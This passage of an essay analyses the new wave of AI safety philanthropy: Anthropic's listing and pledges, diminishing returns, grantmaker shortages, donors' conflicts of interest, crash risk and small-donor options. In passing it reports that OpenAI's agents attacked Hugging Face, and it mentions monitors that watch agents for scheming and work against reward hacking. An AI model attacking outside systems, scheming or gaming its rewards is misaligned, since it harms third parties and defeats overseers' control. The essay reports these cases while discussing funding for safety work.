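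The biggest promises come from Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. An Associated Press report on WFTV values the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity at $112 billion. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports estimates for the company's new Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and the shares Anthropic will add to employees' gifts.

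| Money | Amount | How firm it is | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Planned, and partly committed | AI safety, security and building up the field |
| OpenAI Foundation, one year | At least $1 billion | Planned | Four programmes, one of which includes AI safety |
| OpenAI Foundation, longer term | $25 billion | Pledged | Curing diseases and AI resilience |
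| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion at $95 a share | Company shares set aside | Spreading the benefits of AI |
| Anthropic's employees | About $23 billion | Pledged | Causes they choose |
| Anthropic's match | About $53 billion | Promised if employees give | The same causes |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion at $83 a share | Voluntary and revocable | Causes they choose |

Only the money in the first row is entirely for work on AI risk. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its safety and interpretability research will mostly stay inside the company. At least one founder plans to give to the Trump Accounts savings programme for children. The employees' money looks more relevant, since interviews by TechCrunch suggest that much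 of it will go to effective altruist causes and AI safety research.

The founders' pledge is also "voluntary, revocable" (Canelakes, 2026). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes, though he expects these donors to feel more urgency.

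Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes. If 5% of the lower figure went to AI safety, the field would receive an extra $1.85 billion a year, roughly doubling the funding the bulletin expects for 2026.

### How much less the next dollar does

Funders usually pay for the best projects first, so later money tends to achieve less. If the amount of risk removed grows with the logarithm of annual spending, an extra dollar does half as much good each time spending doubles. A rise from $30 million to $1 billion a year would then cut the value of an extra dollar by a factor of about 33.

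Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate implied that AI work saves 4,000 times as many lives per dollar as bednets. Dividing by 33 reduces this advantage to about 120 times, which still looks enormous but depends on all their disputed inputs, including the guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes and the assumption that the money does no harm on balance. The logarithmic curve is also an assumption, since nobody has measured how returns to AI safety spending fall, and a different curve would give a very different answer.

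| Loss in value of an extra dollar when spending doubles | Total fall from $30 million to $1 billion | Remaining advantage over bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 5.8-fold | About 690 times |
| 50% (the logarithm) | 33-fold | About 120 times |
| 75% | 1,100-fold | About 3.6 times |

Even with the logarithm, 120 may be too low. It comes from applying Greaves and MacAskill's guess to the first extra dollar in a $30 million field, but they were guessing about the average dollar in a $1 billion budget. If that budget had raised spending from $30 million to about $1 billion in a single year, the average dollar would have done about 3.6 times as much good as the last, and the advantage today would be about 1,100. If they meant $1 billion spread over several decades, the advantage is closer to 120.

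If a donor's estimate of AI work's advantage was smaller to begin with, a much smaller fall in cost-effectiveness would erase it. In Thorstad's model, with a constant risk of 20% per century, AI work was only about twice as good as bednets. After a 33-fold fall, it would do about a sixteenth as much good as bednets. For a donor who counts only people alive today, Greaves and MacAskill's figures implied a cost of $12,500 per life saved, and the same fall would raise that to about $417,000. If she puts the risk at 5% instead of their 0.1%, the cost after the fall is about $8,300, roughly twice that of bednets. A government could still find either price acceptable, but this donor would probably buy nets.

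The returns might also have fallen less than any of these curves imply, because the available work has changed. Resolution argues that AI systems can now make real progress on alignment theory, so a researcher can put money into computing power that would have been of little use to her in 2021. The industry has also grown. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its listing and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The total is more than 20 times what philanthropists had given to AI safety by mid-2026. If neglect is measured by the amount of safety work per dollar spent on making AI more capable, the field may be nearly as neglected as before.

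Mendel (2025) reports in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that his team at Coefficient roughly tripled both its staff and its grants in a year, while the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. If returns are logarithmic, tripling the whole field's spending would make an extra dollar do a third as much good. But the team is judging its own grants, and nobody can observe how much risk those grants removed. Coefficient expects each dollar of its global health grants to help people over 2,000 times as much as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year, but it doesn't use that standard for AI safety. 80,000 Hours infers that Coefficient must consider its AI grants about as good, or it wouldn't make them, though this is only evidence of what the staff believe.

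### What money can't buy quickly

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that the world has only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers to decide where the money goes. If they had to place $1.8 billion in a year, each would be responsible for $30 million to $60 million. Muehlhauser says a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without such a hire the money would usually stay in an account.

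Coefficient says its main constraint is staff time. When Mendel was offered the job, he was the only candidate left. The team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. These accounts come from people who were trying to recruit grantmakers, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, whose author used to work at Coefficient. But it would be odd for a foundation to complain about a staff shortage if it could easily spend well without more staff.

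Grantmakers also try to get better applications. Mendel spends most of his time on this, describing the research he wants to fund, suggesting problems to researchers and encouraging applicants to attempt more. Jason Gross, for example, asked him for $10,000 for computing power. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start something ambitious. They founded Theorem, a company that works on proving mathematically that software does what its designers specified. They say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant.

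The example shows that a grantmaker can turn a small request into a new organisation. It is harder to say whether this made AI safer. Theorem later raised money at one of the highest valuations in its start-up programme, which shows that investors expected profits. Mendel hopes that Theorem's methods will help defend software against attack and reduce reward hacking. A charitable funder would want to know whether the company pursues those uses when more profitable ones are available.

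Coefficient has also tried to make each grantmaker faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with Coefficient, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient, thinks two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory and had other job offers would probably not have founded their organisation if the funder had been slower. But a shorter investigation leaves less time to find out how a grant might do harm, and such a mistake is worse when the grant is bigger.

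Experienced researchers are scarce as well. Resolution will pay well above the usual salaries at nonprofits and universities, but it can't match the shares that AI companies offer. Competing on pay also makes each additional researcher expensive. Suppose an organisation employs 20 people at $200,000 each and has to offer $400,000 to attract ten more. If it raises everybody's pay to match, its payroll grows from $4 million to $12 million, so each new researcher effectively costs $800,000. Some of the extra pay may be worthwhile if it stops the first 20 from leaving, but in this example spending triples while the research staff grows by half.

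Funders also need good projects to support. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes critical gaps for which Coefficient has received no good applications. Finding a founder for such a project takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing an existing proposal, and Coefficient's staff closed one of their calls for proposals to make time for it. The next dollar may therefore do little good if it goes to a funder that already has more money than its staff can place, and much more if it pays for a skilled person to find and improve projects.

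### Who decides what counts as a good project

Good projects can seem scarce partly because too few people are able to recognise them. One commenter on Mendel's post complained that few of Coefficient's grantmakers understand the hardest alignment problems well enough to fund the work that specialists think might help. The commenter knew of about ten researchers who could choose such grants, but many of them didn't want to give up research. A *regranting* programme, in which a funder lets outside experts give away part of its money, would let them choose grants while continuing their research. Resolution plans to use some of its grant this way.

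A critic with experience of AI advocacy similarly complains that most grantmakers in the field come from research and so fund more research, even though many good policy ideas have nobody to turn them into draft laws or persuade legislators to pass them. The critic also wants funders to score applications against written criteria, as many public grant programmes do. This would make it easier to see whether funders favour research out of habit. But funders still wouldn't know how many meetings with legislators are worth as much as a good paper, and groups might hold meetings just to score points.

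Spending more on advocacy has its own difficulties. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy groups, most of which use similar tactics. His main example is the response to a nearly 300-page draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which would have created a federal version of the strictest state rules on advanced AI in exchange for overriding many state laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it probably wouldn't have passed anyway. He worries that politicians who care about safety but disagree with these groups will now keep quiet.

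Giving the same groups ten times as much money would buy more of the same strategy, and Leicht expects highly visible spending by rich AI employees to provoke a backlash. He and the critic can both be right if the field is short of new advocacy groups with different political allies. Such groups need founders with political experience, and large grants to existing groups won't produce them.

### What AI companies will pay for anyway

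A donor's effect depends partly on what companies would have done without her. Reuters' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity tools, training and technical support for organisations such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. The company had its own reasons to do this. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier, it was preparing to list its shares, and a utility that learns to use subsidised tools may later pay for them. A donor who offered utilities similar help might add little.

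Companies also pay for research on making their models follow instructions, resist attacks and avoid embarrassing failures, because customers want those things. They fund some outside work through a fund run by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, whose *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million. One recipient, Apollo Research, is developing programs that watch AI agents for signs of scheming. But $5 million is about half a per cent of what Coefficient plans to commit in 2026.

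A company has less reason to fund work that helps its competitors equally, and good reason to avoid work that could delay its own products. Donors should therefore consider funding campaigns for binding rules, research into how countries could verify an agreement to limit AI, safeguards against a company's own leaders using AI to seize power, and public investigations of accidents. OpenAI did bring in outside investigators after the Hugging Face attack, but companies can choose not to.

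Donors also can't assume that companies will keep funding their current safety work. Legal experts told NPR that commercial pressure could influence whether a listed company delays a risky model. At Anthropic, a trust with a duty to the company's social mission can appoint four of the seven directors, but the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders supports them. If Anthropic cut its alignment team after a bad year, donors would again need to fund work they had sensibly left to the company.

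### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Many of the field's new donors will be rich only because AI companies are valuable. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of these companies is coming to depend on their share prices. Her example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents and relies on funding from Coefficient. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list.

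Pledging to give the money away doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Suppose a founder owns $20 billion of shares, and a proposed law delaying the most powerful models would cut the shares' value by 10%. If he keeps his promise to give away 80%, the law would cost him $400 million and his charities $1.6 billion. He might oppose the law because he wants to help as many people as possible, and sincerely believe that his own wealth has nothing to do with it.

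Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* says it is reasonable to suspect that groups such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute will receive little of Anthropic's money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient might also have refused because it thinks a campaign to pause AI would fail or do harm. An outsider can't tell from the list of grants which reason mattered more. Some large funders do support restrictions. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, includes speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities.

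Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer with no Anthropic shares could still worry about losing donors who have them. Reviewers could reduce this problem by publishing their donors' names and limiting how much of their budget comes from people at any one company they assess.

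### If the market crashes

Transformer valued the founders' pledge at about $38 billion in early 2026, and by November it was worth three times as much. Its value can fall just as fast. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and fell 13% on the second. That fall cut the value of the Public Benefit Fund by about $11 billion, more than twice what philanthropists had given to AI safety in total by mid-2026.

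The fund's rules make it even more sensitive to the share price. Its stake may grow by two percentage points each time Anthropic's valuation rises by more than 50% of its level at the listing. The fund's shares were worth about $70 billion at $83 each. If the price rose by just over 50%, to just above $124.50, they would be worth about $148 billion with the extra two points, more than double their earlier value.

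The field lost a major donor in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Nonprofits that had counted on grants from its charitable fund either never received them or faced demands to return the money. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the nonprofit SecureBio, expects that gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares would be safe from such demands even if the whole AI industry collapsed. But money that employees had promised but not yet given could still disappear.

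While prices are high, a grantee can prepare for a crash by checking whether the donor has transferred the money or only promised it, whether the donor's other investments also depend on AI, and how long the organisation could pay its staff if its largest donor stopped giving. Resolution began with Coefficient as its only funder and plans to find others once it has results, which would be harder if a crash came first.

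The possibility of a crash also affects when a donor should give. Kaufman argues that if a lot of money will reach the field next year, a dollar is worth more this year. Coefficient adds that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is more useful to them than money in two years. Both are good reasons to give before Anthropic's employees can sell.

But suppose a donor thinks the field's spending will either triple next year or, after a crash, fall to a third. If returns are logarithmic, a dollar she saves will do a third as much good as a dollar given now in the first case, and three times as much in the second. Waiting is better if she puts the chance of a crash above 25%, even if she thinks growth is more likely. She would have to keep her savings in something that wouldn't fall with AI shares. The calculation also leaves out the chance that transformative AI arrives while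 she waits, or that a crash slows AI companies and makes safety work less urgent.

### What small donors can fund

Coefficient made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, by the bulletin's count, averaging about $1.8 million. Manifund, an online grantmaking platform, made 234, averaging about $26,000. A grantmaker responsible for $30 million a year can't spend many days on a $20,000 request, but whether to fund it may be a small donor's most important decision of the year. Manifund publishes its grants, lets individual experts choose where to send money, and can pay within days. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects, though it is reorganising and payments may be slow.

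Small donors can meet some of the field's needs. A researcher may need computing power for one experiment, or a few months' salary between jobs. But if a small donor had paid for the experiment Gross first proposed, Gross would have got his $10,000 without the conversations that led to a company. To help in that way, small donors also have to offer advice and introductions, or give through someone who can.

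Individuals can also give in ways that foundations can't. American charitable foundations cannot legally fund election campaigns, and Anthropic has ruled out using its fund's shares for lobbying or political giving anywhere. Citizens can give to candidates, within legal limits, and to groups that lobby. A candidate with thousands of small donors is also harder to accuse of selling her support to rich AI employees, which addresses part of Leicht's worry.

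A large funder's own donors can restrict it as well. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, once stopped paying for several causes that Coefficient's staff had supported. Small donors can keep such work going and fund organisations that criticise Coefficient or the AI companies. An organisation with many small donors can also survive losing one. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any single funder and that he sees an outsize role for midsize donors.

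Small donors risk funding projects that experts sensibly turned down. 80,000 Hours warns grantmakers that other funders may have passed over a proposal for good reasons. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* reports that the projects large funders reject don't look mostly bad, but it was written by a grantmaker who disagrees with those funders about which research matters, so this assessment partly reflects that disagreement. A small donor is most likely to find a good project where she knows more than the large funders do, for instance because she has worked with the applicant. If she doesn't know more, she can still ask which funders said no and what reasons they gave.
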